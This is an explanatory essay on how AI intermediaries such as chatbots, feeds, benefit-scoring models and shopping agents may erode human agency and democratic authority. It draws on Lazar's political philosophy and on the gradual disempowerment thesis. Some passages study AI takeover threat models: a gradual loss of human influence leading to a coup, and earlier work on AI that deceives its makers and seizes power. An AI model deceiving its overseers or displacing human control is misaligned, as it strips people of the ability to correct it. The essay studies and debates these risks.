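# Does AI that mediates relationships, government and the economy erode human agency and democratic legitimacy?

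## What it means for AI to stand between people

An algorithmic intermediary is a computational system that carries communication or action between people and shapes it in the process. The political philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, applies the term to social media, online shops, search engines, messaging apps and chatbots such as ChatGPT. With AI, these systems now also draft the messages people send each other, help officials sort claims and cases, and shop on a customer's behalf. Critics argue that this weakens people's ability to steer their own lives and institutions, and weakens governments' claim to rule by consent. Others reply that people and institutions adapt to new tools, or that AI can increase human control.

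Some intermediaries only carry messages. A telephone line transmits every call the same way, whoever is speaking and whatever they say. A social media feed also carries messages between people, but it ranks posts, suggests new contacts and adjusts the ranking as users respond. Lazar distinguishes algorithmic intermediaries by this capacity to monitor a relation between people and intervene in it in real time. The boundary is not sharp. Lazar includes email, for example, because providers scan and filter it.

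Whoever designs or runs such a system holds intermediary power, the power to govern people's relations with one another through the system that connects them. Lazar contrasts it with the extrinsic power of laws and walls, which constrain those relations from outside, whereas intermediary power shapes them from within. People can still break a law if they risk the penalty, but a platform's designers can make an act impossible, as Meta did when it stopped users of its virtual world Horizons from entering the space around another person's avatar.

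Human go-betweens have always had some of this power. Brokers and matchmakers learn what each side wants and shape the dealings between them, often to their own profit, but each can handle only so many clients. Laws and languages reach everybody but change slowly. In Lazar's account, software combines the reach of a law with the adaptability of a broker. When Mark Zuckerberg chose to change Facebook's news feed so that polarising political posts would spread less, he altered a channel between billions of people. Users also gain power over one another, because the channel that lets them cooperate also lets them harass and deceive.

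### Three everyday cases

Suppose a woman has to tell an old friend that she will miss his wedding. She types the reason into a chatbot, asks for a warm apology, changes a phrase in the result and sends it. She decided to write, supplied the facts and approved the text, but the chatbot's first draft set the length of the apology, how much it explained and whether it offered a visit later in the year. Most of those choices probably remained in the message she sent. If the friend uses software that summarises his messages, that software also selects which parts of hers reach him.

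Joyce Hatzidakis, an art teacher in California, described a milder, real case to reporters. She scribbles a note to a pupil's parents without worrying about the wording, tells a chatbot what tone she wants, and has it revise again if the result is not quite right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that she now gets fewer complaints. Hatzidakis keeps a good deal of control because she picks the tone and rereads the text. But the parents' evidence about her has changed, because the patience they read in the note may come partly from the chatbot's wording.

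Suppose a man claims a housing benefit. A model compares his form with past claims and scores it for the risk of error or fraud. Claims with low scores go straight to payment, and those with high scores go to a caseworker, who can approve the claim, ask for more papers or refuse. She still makes a decision, but other people have already chosen which past claims count as fraudulent, which facts enter the score and how high a score triggers a check. The file also reaches her already marked as suspicious. The claimant decides what to enter on the form and whether to appeal, but he can hardly contest a score he has never heard of.

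Under Lazar's definition, this model may not be an intermediary. He excludes systems that only inform an official's judgment, such as the risk scores that judges consult on bail, because people don't communicate with each other through them. A scoring model that only advises the caseworker is excluded for the same reason. If the software receives the claim, asks the questions and returns the answer, it does stand between the citizen and the state. The distinction matters more for the theory of power than for the claimant, who in either case needs to know how the state reached its decision and how to challenge it.

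The last case involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. A shopper asks the agent to find a washing machine that costs under $700 and will last. The agent searches, discards most of the results and presents one machine for approval. The shopper set the budget and can still say no, but the agent's design determined which shops it searched and how it judged durability, perhaps by warranty length or average customer rating. She never saw the machines it discarded. If the company behind the agent takes a commission from some sellers, she may not be able to tell from the recommendation. Sellers also now have a reason to fit their listings to the agent's criteria before the shopper's.

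Lazar expects that agents of this kind could also become universal intermediaries between people and all digital technology, letting anyone do whatever a computer can do without knowing the commands. In all three cases, the person still makes the final decision but no longer does much of the work of framing the options.

### Agency and democratic legitimacy

Agency is the capacity to form one's own judgments and act on them effectively. A person can lack either part of it. She may act energetically on opinions taken ready-made from a feed, or have clear opinions of her own but be unable to get any office to respond to them. Collective agency is the same capacity in a group or a people. It is close to what Lazar calls collective self-determination, in which people jointly take charge of the social structures, mostly unintended, that shape their choices.

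Agency concerns whose judgment produced an outcome and whether the person could have produced a different one. It is distinct from welfare, which is how well things turn out, and convenience, which is how little effort they take. The shopper's new washing machine may be better than any she would have picked herself, but she may be unable to say what makes it good, or to notice if the agent starts to favour a sponsor next year.

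Delegating can itself be an exercise of agency. People hire accountants and follow their doctors' advice, and few would say that this gives them less control over their lives. Delegation leaves a person's agency intact as long as she can judge the results, change the instructions and take the task back, and it frees time for things she cares about more. She starts to lose agency when those abilities fade or the provider makes them hard to exercise. Whether this happens in practice has to be established by evidence, because it doesn't follow from the definition.

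People who use AI report both benefits and something like this loss. Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed US adults in May 2026 for *Human Purpose in Peril* and found mostly positive reactions. Users said that chatbots had helped them learn new things, or had given better advice than family or friends might have. But 39% of users felt they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. These figures record how users felt, so they could overstate or understate any actual loss of skill.

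Agency also requires more than freedom from interference, since nobody interferes with the shopper. Lazar bases his argument on negative liberty, meaning protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, because he wants premises that most readers share. He adds in a note that positive liberty, the ability to make authentic choices between desirable options, may ultimately prove central. The worry about agency is much closer to positive liberty.

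Power is democratically legitimate when those entitled to exercise it do so, under procedures that citizens can know, challenge and change. Legitimacy is different from good results, though everyday speech often conflates them. In the benefit claim example, the scoring model might send money to the right people more often than the caseworkers did. The procedure would still be bad if claimants received no reasons and had nobody to appeal to. Even if the government added reasons and an appeal, the model's authority would still be in question if a software vendor had chosen the cut-off score and no minister or parliament had approved it. Lazar treats results, procedure and authority as separate tests of justified power, and notes that most political philosophers use "legitimacy" only for authority. The broader sense, which covers both procedure and authority, suits this debate because critics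 attack AI systems on both counts.

### How common it is in late 2026

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, and that over 100 million of them pay. The company gave the new figures at a press briefing about personal AI agents, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. The actual number of people may be lower, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own research, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

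Surveys in the United States give a closer picture, though they disagree. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of adults in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. In May, Rainie and Anderson put the share who had used a large language model in just the past week at 65%. Three months of growth can hardly account for that gap, so differences in samples and wording probably explain much of it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, including 4% who use them almost constantly.

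Most of this use concerns information. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as adults overall to use them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found in October that only 8% of adults were asking chatbots about the 2026 elections.

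In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use reached 44% in the technology sector. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) estimates from survey data that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours that workers said AI saved them.

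In Gallup's November follow-up, frequent AI users said they spent less time searching and writing, and most reported no change in how much they collaborated (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). So far, AI seems to have taken over some of the drafting and searching in most offices without much changing how colleagues deal with each other.

Government use is harder to count because people may never learn that a model scored their claim, and so cannot report it to a pollster. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI already helps governments allocate resources and increasingly informs the decisions of courts, bureaucracies and electoral systems. Lazar mentions models that flag children at risk of abuse, prompting visits from care workers. Chatbot surveys also miss feeds, filters and search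 rankings, which are older than chatbots and reach more people, including those who have never used one.

### Where the debate comes from

The philosopher John Dewey argued in the 1920s that steam and electricity had changed how people associate more than anything before them, and that political philosophy had to catch up. Lazar applies that argument to computing. Other writers examined the power of software in the years between Dewey and Lazar. Joel Reidenberg described a "lex informatica", a kind of law set by code, in 1997, and Lawrence Lessig asked who may properly exercise that power. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues drew wide attention to the risk scores used in American criminal courts, and in 2017 Karen Yeung described "hypernudging", in which a system keeps adjusting its prompts to each user's past behaviour. Chatbots then extended the debate to private conversation. By 2025 some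 researchers were warning of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps. The 2026 handbook that Pournaras and colleagues introduce is about how democracies could use AI to repair themselves.

This has led to five positions. One is that institutions serve people largely because they need people's labour and cooperation, and will serve them less as AI supplies both. Lazar and others object that the companies behind AI intermediaries govern people who never authorised them to, however good the results are. Some critics fear that people who let AI handle their dealings with others will lose some of their moral attention, the habit of noticing other people's needs and giving them due weight. Sceptics of all three warnings answer that people learn when to trust a new tool and that institutions revise their rules around it. The most hopeful view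 is that AI can give people more control than before by making expert help and a hearing in public debate available to those who lacked them.

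## The view that institutions serve people because they need them

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state to AI without any sudden takeover, and that the loss could become permanent. A revised version, *Position* (2025), appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). By October 2026, CBS News had covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

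Kulveit's February 2025 blog post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* summarizes the view that economies and states suit people mostly because people are useful to them, and that they will suit people less well when human thinking stops being useful. In this gradual scenario, every AI may do exactly what its operator asks, whereas most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with systems that deceive their makers and seize power abruptly.

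### The six claims

The paper borrows the word "alignment" from AI research, where it usually means getting an AI to do what people intend. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it rewards and produces outcomes people want. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned at present, though nothing guarantees that they will stay so. (Empirical.)
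2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate steering, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. (Empirical, but a claim about causes.)
3. If AI supplies more of the labour and thought, people will lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want. (Prediction.)
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. (The bad rewards are an empirical matter, and AI's effect on them is a prediction.)
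5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. (Empirical for the past, a prediction for AI.)
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. (Prediction.)

The claim that institutions serve people today is fairly modest. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours concedes in *Gradual disempowerment* that institutions also produce wars and pollution, but notes that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 critique, points out that much depends on this starting point, because AI has less alignment to take away if institutions already serve people badly.

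The claim about causes is harder to check. No large society has ever run without human labour, so nobody can compare one that depends on its people's labour with one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore rely on the closest real cases, rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend little on taxing their citizens.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment is deliberate action to steer an institution, such as voting, suing, regulating or boycotting. Implicit alignment doesn't require that intent. A factory owner who wants workers to turn up has to pay a wage they can live on. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. An official can delay carrying out an order she finds cruel, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

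Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even states that seized property, revoked rights and organised genocides depended on people, so people kept some influence, and a state that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. If AI does the work, this limit on how badly a state can treat people may disappear. Explicit control would weaken too, since a government can more easily ignore voters who have no labour or taxes to withhold.

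Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, puts the point more strongly in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks citizens have little real control over their governments, even in the West. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. In his view, Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth.

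Duvenaud's example of a country whose people lack control is North Korea, but its government needs farmers and soldiers too, and it treats them terribly. Being needed therefore can't be enough to make a government treat people well. Duvenaud's account seems to depend on educated, free people having been the most productive, which gave governments a reason to tolerate their freedom. Rich democracies pose the opposite problem, because they spend heavily on pensioners whose labour they no longer need. A defender could answer that pensioners vote and that workers expect to retire, but that answer assumes voting matters more than Duvenaud thinks it does.

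### The economy

People influence an economy as workers and as buyers. They earn wages, and how they spend them largely determines what firms produce. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in nearly all mental work, including the new jobs to which displaced workers would otherwise move.

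Economists usually object that the number of jobs isn't fixed, and that even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can still be worth hiring for the tasks where the gap is smallest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but replies that an unreliable worker can be more trouble than they are worth, even at a very low wage. Firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, he says, even if it were legal. He expects that firms will come to see adults the same way, and that a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge of an operation will look reckless.

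The paper gives four reasons why firms would replace people even if nobody wanted that. The most familiar is competitive pressure. A firm whose managers check every decision about investment or supplies will be slower than a rival that leaves those decisions to AI. 80,000 Hours imagines a case in which a board overrules its AI's strategy and the share price plummets because the AI's plan was better.

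AI is also easier to scale than human labour. An engineer takes years to train and cannot be copied, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow, at any hour, and retrain them all at once for a new task. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer businesses that grow by adding computers over those that grow by hiring.

Kulveit and colleagues use "governance gaps" to mean that the law burdens human labour more than AI. Employers have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax. Software carries few comparable costs, and regulators may take years to work out equivalents.

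Investment in human skills can fall before AI is good enough to replace them. Students, employers and governments who expect AI to do a job in ten years have less reason to pay for long training now. Fewer people then learn the skill, which makes AI the better choice sooner. Duvenaud expects investors to ask why they should put money into universities and other forms of human capital at all.

Replacement on this scale is still a forecast. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Douglas, Duvenaud and two colleagues, describes a likely intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of people and AI, before they compete with AI agents. The people in those teams may suffer situational disempowerment, meaning that they form inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act contrary to their values. If such teams still outcompete others, important work could depart from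 human values while people still hold the jobs.

Douglas also thinks that some readers reduced the paper to a warning about competition. In *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, he notes that technology can strengthen one drive within a person at the expense of the others, as certain drugs do, without giving anyone a competitive advantage. Controlling competition would therefore solve only part of the problem.

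### Culture

The paper treats culture (the beliefs, norms, stories and art that people pass on) as evolving. Ideas vary, and some spread while others die out. Until recently, ideas could spread only through human minds, and a group with a sufficiently harmful culture tended to lose out to its neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that believed in "no violence and no sex" and no longer exists. He thinks this check was already weak before AI, because societies have become richer and share more of a single global culture.

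AI could loosen the connection between culture and human needs in several ways. It produces articles, songs and videos that people used to make. It also serves as a companion, so some people form their sense of what is normal partly by talking with it. And it selects ideas, as a social media feed does when it ranks posts. Duvenaud adds that AI agents may increasingly exchange ideas with each other, and that norms could then develop with hardly any human involvement. People already have a reason to fight over how ChatGPT frames a controversy, as they once fought over the wording of Wikipedia articles.

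Kulveit and colleagues worry that people have weak "cultural antibodies" against these influences, meaning habits and norms that protect them from harmful ideas. People have had generations to learn to discount advertisements and be wary of a salesman's compliments, but only a few years with chatbots that can hold a long, friendly and personal conversation at any time. AI also speeds up the making and testing of new cultural material, so a harmful idea may spread widely before anyone learns to recognise it.

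Clickbait shows how this could happen without any disobedient AI. Many viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know what they are making, but those who make longer educational videos instead lose views. Duvenaud points out that giving every video maker a perfectly obedient AI would not remove the reward for clickbait. They would probably get better at producing it.

The cultural part of the argument is the least developed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, called it perhaps the most original of the three parts and the hardest to grasp. A critic in *Gradual disempowerment*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, agreed that AI would produce better-tailored content and AI friends, but couldn't see how these would fool everybody about the state of the world. The argument may not depend on fooling everybody, since well-informed people can still be divided or distracted.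 But the paper doesn't establish how strong the effect would have to be.

### The state

A modern state needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could reduce its need for them in each role. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies' profits has less to lose if its citizens are poor or badly educated. A ruler with automated police and weapons doesn't have to worry that troops will refuse an order. When software handles the files, fewer clerks can object to a policy or leak it.

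Rivalry between countries could push in the same direction. Wiblin suggested in the interview that liberal democracy spread largely because it made countries more productive and militarily stronger. If human work no longer adds much to productivity or military strength, a government could stop educating or consulting its people without falling behind. Duvenaud agreed and added that countries that let people participate meaningfully would probably be at a disadvantage.

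AI could also help officials write and apply laws too long and intricate for any person to master. Citizens would then need AI to find out what the law requires of them, and legislators might need it to understand what they were voting on. Parliament, courts and elections could remain in place while fewer and fewer people understood what they produced. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a loss of human influence even if every rule is sensible.

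### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is relative when people lose their share of influence but still live well, perhaps better than ever, and absolute when they can no longer meet their basic needs. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while human incomes double. People can buy twice as much, but their share of total income falls to a fifth of what it was, and firms have more reason to serve other buyers, such as companies run by AI. If those companies bid for the same land, energy and materials, they may eventually push the price of food and housing beyond what people can pay, making the disempowerment absolute despite the economy's growth.

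Rising living standards are therefore evidence against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment. People also disagree about how bad relative disempowerment would be. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI systems. But people who have lost their influence could do little if that management later changed for the worse.

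Other critics accept much of the mechanism but expect a different outcome. The LessWrong critic thought power would end up with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, and asked for one plausible story in which nobody came out ahead. This objection depends on people still owning capital, whereas Douglas expects property rights not to hold by default. One of the paper's authors replied that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it makes a takeover more likely. Duvenaud likewise thinks the most likely course is a gradual loss followed by a fast one, such as a coup after much of the military has been automated. On this view, the gradual process may do harm mainly by removing the people who could have stopped a coup.

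### Why one system may not rescue another

If AI takes people's wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden of protecting human influence from the economy to the state just as the state, too, needs people less.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 of it in tax. AI takes over her job, and the government replaces her after-tax income with a payment of $40,000. She can buy exactly what she could before, but no employer needs her work any more, and the government, which used to gain $10,000 a year from her, now spends $40,000 on her. When she worked, she could change jobs or go on strike. Now she depends on a single payer for her living and has little to bargain with except her vote.

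The government also now gets its revenue from a small number of AI companies, which can use their wealth to lobby it or threaten to move abroad. If it cuts the worker's payment by a tenth, it saves money and loses no output. It may still pay her generously, out of principle or fear of the voters, but it no longer needs her to prosper in order to fund itself.

Duvenaud expects that such an arrangement would make politics much more tense. If people can raise their income only by persuading the government to pay their group more, many will become something like full-time activists. Governments will then face constant pressure from whichever group is winning at the time, and will have a reason to reduce citizens' power to apply it.

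Culture could protect the vote if citizens valued democracy and punished a government that neglected them, but they would have to recognise the neglect and organise against it while AI produces and selects much of what they read. Kulveit calls this pattern of argument a shell game because each answer he hears relies on another system for protection: states can regulate economies, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but he objects that all three systems are becoming less reliant on people at the same time, so they may fail together. He finds the mistake most common among specialists in one field, who tend to assume that the other systems will go on working as before.

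This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on a single institution, but it doesn't show that the systems must fail together. A government could introduce the payments while workers still had bargaining power and write them into a constitution. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies directly instead of relying on an annual budget. People would still depend on courts and property law, but a government might find these separate institutions harder to override than a budget line. The objection is strongest if the protections come after workers have lost their bargaining power.

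Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that better advice could also help people keep control. An AI that really served its user could warn her that a policy would weaken her rights and help her find others who object. But he doubts this would be enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as when they saw a world war brewing and their efforts to prevent it added to the problem. He also worries that a government may not let the public have AI that is good at organising protests against it, in which case officials would use the full version and everyone else a "hobbled" one.

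Kulveit expects the most capable AI systems to come from powerful companies and governments, which will already depend on weaker AI by the time they build them. People who hope that aligned AI will solve the problem often picture a system that faithfully represents them personally. An AI that follows its developers' intentions might not do this, because the developers may pursue other interests.

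### Measurements and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence in each system separately. For the economy, they suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of company decisions that AI makes, and how much it spends without supervision. For culture, researchers could measure what share of widely read or watched material comes from AI, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. For the state, they could track the complexity of legislation, AI's role in law, policy and security, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

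Most of these figures measure how much AI is present, not how much control people have lost. Managers may fully control a company whose AI makes 90% of its routine purchases, while a government could lose control to an AI that makes only a few decisions, if they are the important ones. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for research to separate useful assistance from harmful displacement, find the thresholds beyond which people can't recover their influence, and test which remedies work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats these priorities for military AI and adds that the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Douglas says indicators and policy is the project he most wishes he could do but isn't doing.

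Some proposed remedies would limit AI's influence. Governments could require a person to review or approve important decisions, or restrict the ability of AI systems to own assets and trade. They could also tax AI revenue progressively and use the money to help people participate in the economy. Social norms could discourage people from handing over too much to AI. *Position* (2026) argues that governments must pass a "token tax" on AI early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. That timing follows from the shifted burden, but even an early tax would leave the dependence in place.

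Other remedies would increase human influence, but few exist in a usable form. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that pursue a person's interests competently enough to keep up with other AI. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values.

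Restrictions put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage. A country that requires human approval may lose business to one that doesn't, so many of the measures would need international agreement. Douglas thinks such red tape is "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". Krueger, who has since founded a nonprofit called Evitable, now favors a more drastic remedy. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and says that human disempowerment and extinction, whether sudden or gradual, could be "more likely than not". 80,000 Hours takes the problem seriously but says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are.

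The paper itself admits that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### What has to be true

The argument can fail at several points. For its full conclusion, all of these have to hold:

- AI comes to do most valuable work better or more cheaply than people, and firms and governments use it to replace people more than to assist them.
- Institutions serve people largely because they rely on their labour, taxes and cooperation. Laws, elections and shared values would not be enough without that reliance.
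- People who lose their value as workers can't keep comparable influence as owners, buyers or voters.
- People who rely on AI for advice and company don't notice and correct a loss of judgment in time.
- AI does more to divide or mislead citizens than to inform them and help them act together.
- Citizens can't effectively challenge the decisions that governments and companies make with AI.
- Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other faster than any one of them can repair the rest.
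- Institutions adapt more slowly than dependence on AI grows, an assumption that exposes the argument to the charge of technological determinism, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) faults such scenarios for neglecting how societies take up technology.

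## The view that the power of AI intermediaries lacks democratic authority

Some political philosophers object to power that companies and agencies already hold, and would object even if these organizations' AI systems decided every case well. On their view, a company can treat its users kindly and still have no right to govern them. This differs from gradual disempowerment, which is mostly a forecast about what happens as AI takes over people's work.

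Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. He thinks it always needs a justification, even when the powerful mean well. The risk of wrongful interference reduces the liberty of anyone under another person's power. Power also creates a hierarchy between them, which conflicts with relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members recognise one another as moral equals. And a group in which one member has power over all the others doesn't govern itself.

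The demand is strictest when someone uses power to govern, which for Lazar means deciding, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. A platform governs a user when it blocks her video because its software detects a copyrighted song, since it applies a norm and settles a dispute between her and the song's owner. It only influences her when it targets an advertisement at her.

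### Removing options in advance

Software designers can make some acts impossible, as Meta did with its avatars, make others awkward, and provide the ones they approve of. Lazar calls all of this pre-emptive governance. Chatbot companies practise it when they train a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb. Lazar argues that the real target of this training is the user, who loses an option, although the companies describe it as controlling the model.

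He adds that the model itself exercises some of the power, because its developers can't foresee how it will apply vague principles. Anthropic's first constitution for its chatbot Claude combined parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service and didn't rank its principles, so the model had to weigh them against each other. Better drafting could reduce that problem, but it wouldn't settle who had the right to write the principles.

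Lazar imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time and cannot break the rules. Nobody can steal or commit assault, and software stops any message that violates the designers' norms. Philosophers have mostly asked what gives a state the right to coerce people, or why citizens should obey the law. Neither question arises in Pre-Emptopolis, because nobody is punished and nobody can disobey. Its inhabitants could still ask who gave the designers the right to choose the rules. Lazar concludes that authority is the right to govern, whatever the means, and that the right to coerce is only one form of it.

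Law also has what he calls two "accidental virtues". Legislators who want people to comply voluntarily have to tell them the rules, and people who know the rules can criticise them or break them openly in protest. Similarly, when nobody can predict who will fall ill, insurance makes lucky customers subsidise unlucky ones without anyone planning it, though genetic testing could end that. Software enforces rules equally well whether or not people know about them, so its designers have to deliberately publicise the rules and leave room for protest.

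In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), the philosopher Renée Jørgensen argues that this contrast makes the law look better than it is, because legal systems have long removed options silently. Into the 1880s, the law in the United States defined a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person, so married women could not keep property in their own names and had no prohibition they could disobey.

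For Jørgensen, the important difference is between acts that exist only where rules create them, such as marrying or running for office, and acts such as speaking. An authority can withhold the first kind completely, online or offline, but people can speak in so many ways that police and content filters both struggle to stop them. When Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, their supporters online got past the filters with long posts repeating the characters for "good" and "correct".

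She accepts that automation makes some things worse, because it leaves fewer officials who might quietly decline to enforce a rule, and because the public may object less to a blocked post than to a prison sentence. Her historical point seems right, and it weakens Lazar's claim that software governs in a distinctively invisible way. But it extends the demand for justification to the law as well, without exempting the platforms.

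### Ends, procedure and authority

Lazar asks what governing power is for, how it is used and who holds it. Its ends must be justified. Its procedures must be legitimate, so those in power must stay within defined limits, apply public rules consistently, let people answer the case against them and face removal if they abuse their position. Those in power must also have proper authority, which Lazar thinks only the people subject to the power can give them, through democratic procedures.

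A body can use its power for good ends and follow proper procedures but still lack the authority to govern. Lazar gives the example of the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but thinks it has no authority to govern because Facebook created it on its own initiative. He makes a similar complaint about AI companies that promise to align their models with human values. At best, the promise addresses the ends their power serves, and the companies themselves still decide which values count.

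### The publicity requirement

Citizens can't apply these tests to power they know nothing about. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) therefore also requires publicity, meaning that any reasonably competent member of a community must be able to determine whether those who govern it do so legitimately and with proper authority.

He asks readers to imagine a state that always acts well but whose citizens can never find out how it makes decisions or who empowered it. These citizens couldn't hold anyone to account. They also wouldn't be their rulers' equals, he argues, because equality depends partly on people being able to tell that others treat them as equals. Their authorisation would mean little, because authorisation, like consent, has doubtful force when people don't know what they are agreeing to, and they can hardly withdraw it if they don't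 know whether it is still in effect.

In another of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up some litter. The stranger cannot show that she is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. One could answer that she has the authority and only lacks proof of it. In that case, secrecy makes power impossible to check but not illegitimate, and publicity is a safeguard for legitimacy rather than part of it. Citizens would have nearly as much reason to demand explanations either way.

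The explanations Lazar wants are less technical than one might expect. He doesn't ask anyone to trace a decision through billions of numbers inside a model, or to send every citizen an account of every decision. Those in power mainly owe explanations to the political community, and have to be able to produce them on request. They should be able to show:

- which rules the system applies (in Australia's Robodebt scheme, it took a lawsuit to reveal that debt notices rested on an improper income-averaging rule)
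- what data it learned from, and whether that data is appropriate evidence
- whether it treats like cases alike, for example by changing only a person's race and comparing the results
- whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the decision
- which people are responsible for it, and how their authority traces back to the public.

Publicity is hard to achieve because companies keep their systems secret, the systems have too many layers for one person to grasp, and machine learning produces models that even specialists can't interpret. Secrecy is a choice, and Lazar thinks the kinds of explanation he lists are already technically possible. Yet in *Governing the Algorithmic City* he calls publicity "a forlorn hope in many cases" and doubts that the most powerful AI systems could satisfy it. Both judgments could be right about different systems, since an agency can publish the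 rules and data behind a benefit score, but nobody can predict how a chatbot will balance its principles in the next conversation.

### A platform that ranks political speech

Suppose a social media company sets its feed to show fewer posts that a model rates as politically divisive. Reducing hostility is a plausible goal, but the model might give a post protesting police violence the same rating as an insult. Leaving the feed alone wouldn't avoid the problem. Lazar argues that any ranking promotes some posts at the expense of others, and that extreme and emotive posts rise when nobody manages the feed. Unlike a government, the company can't set a few limits on public debate and then stay out of it.

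Jørgensen doubts that governments are ever neutral between people's purposes, since even a park bench serves some and frustrates others. She also denies that a platform endorses every sentence it lets people post. That is a good defence of allowing a post, but a weaker defence of ranking, because the company then influences how many people see each post.

The procedure probably fails currently. A campaigner whose audience shrinks may be unable to tell whether the model demoted her posts or readers lost interest, and she can't appeal against a demotion she doesn't know about. The company could fix much of this by publishing its criteria, notifying people whose posts it demotes, hearing appeals and letting outsiders test whether similar posts from rival parties get similar treatment. Checking the whole system matters more here than explaining single decisions. One demoted post matters little,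 but Lazar thinks a platform's choices about what to amplify can decisively affect public debate.

Even after those reforms, the company would have chosen the goal alone and could drop it at any time. Users never authorised the company to decide which political speech is divisive. A government has a better claim to speak for the public, but a ruling party that controlled the ranking could use it to suppress its critics. Many users would also live in countries where that government has no mandate. Authority is therefore the hardest of the three tests for such a platform to pass.

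### Danaher's doubts about resistance and reform

The philosopher John Danaher made a related argument about governments in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in public decisions and understand them. He worried that people would be unable to follow the reasoning behind these decisions even if they could see it. This concerned him at least as much as the secret collection of personal data, which others had worried about.

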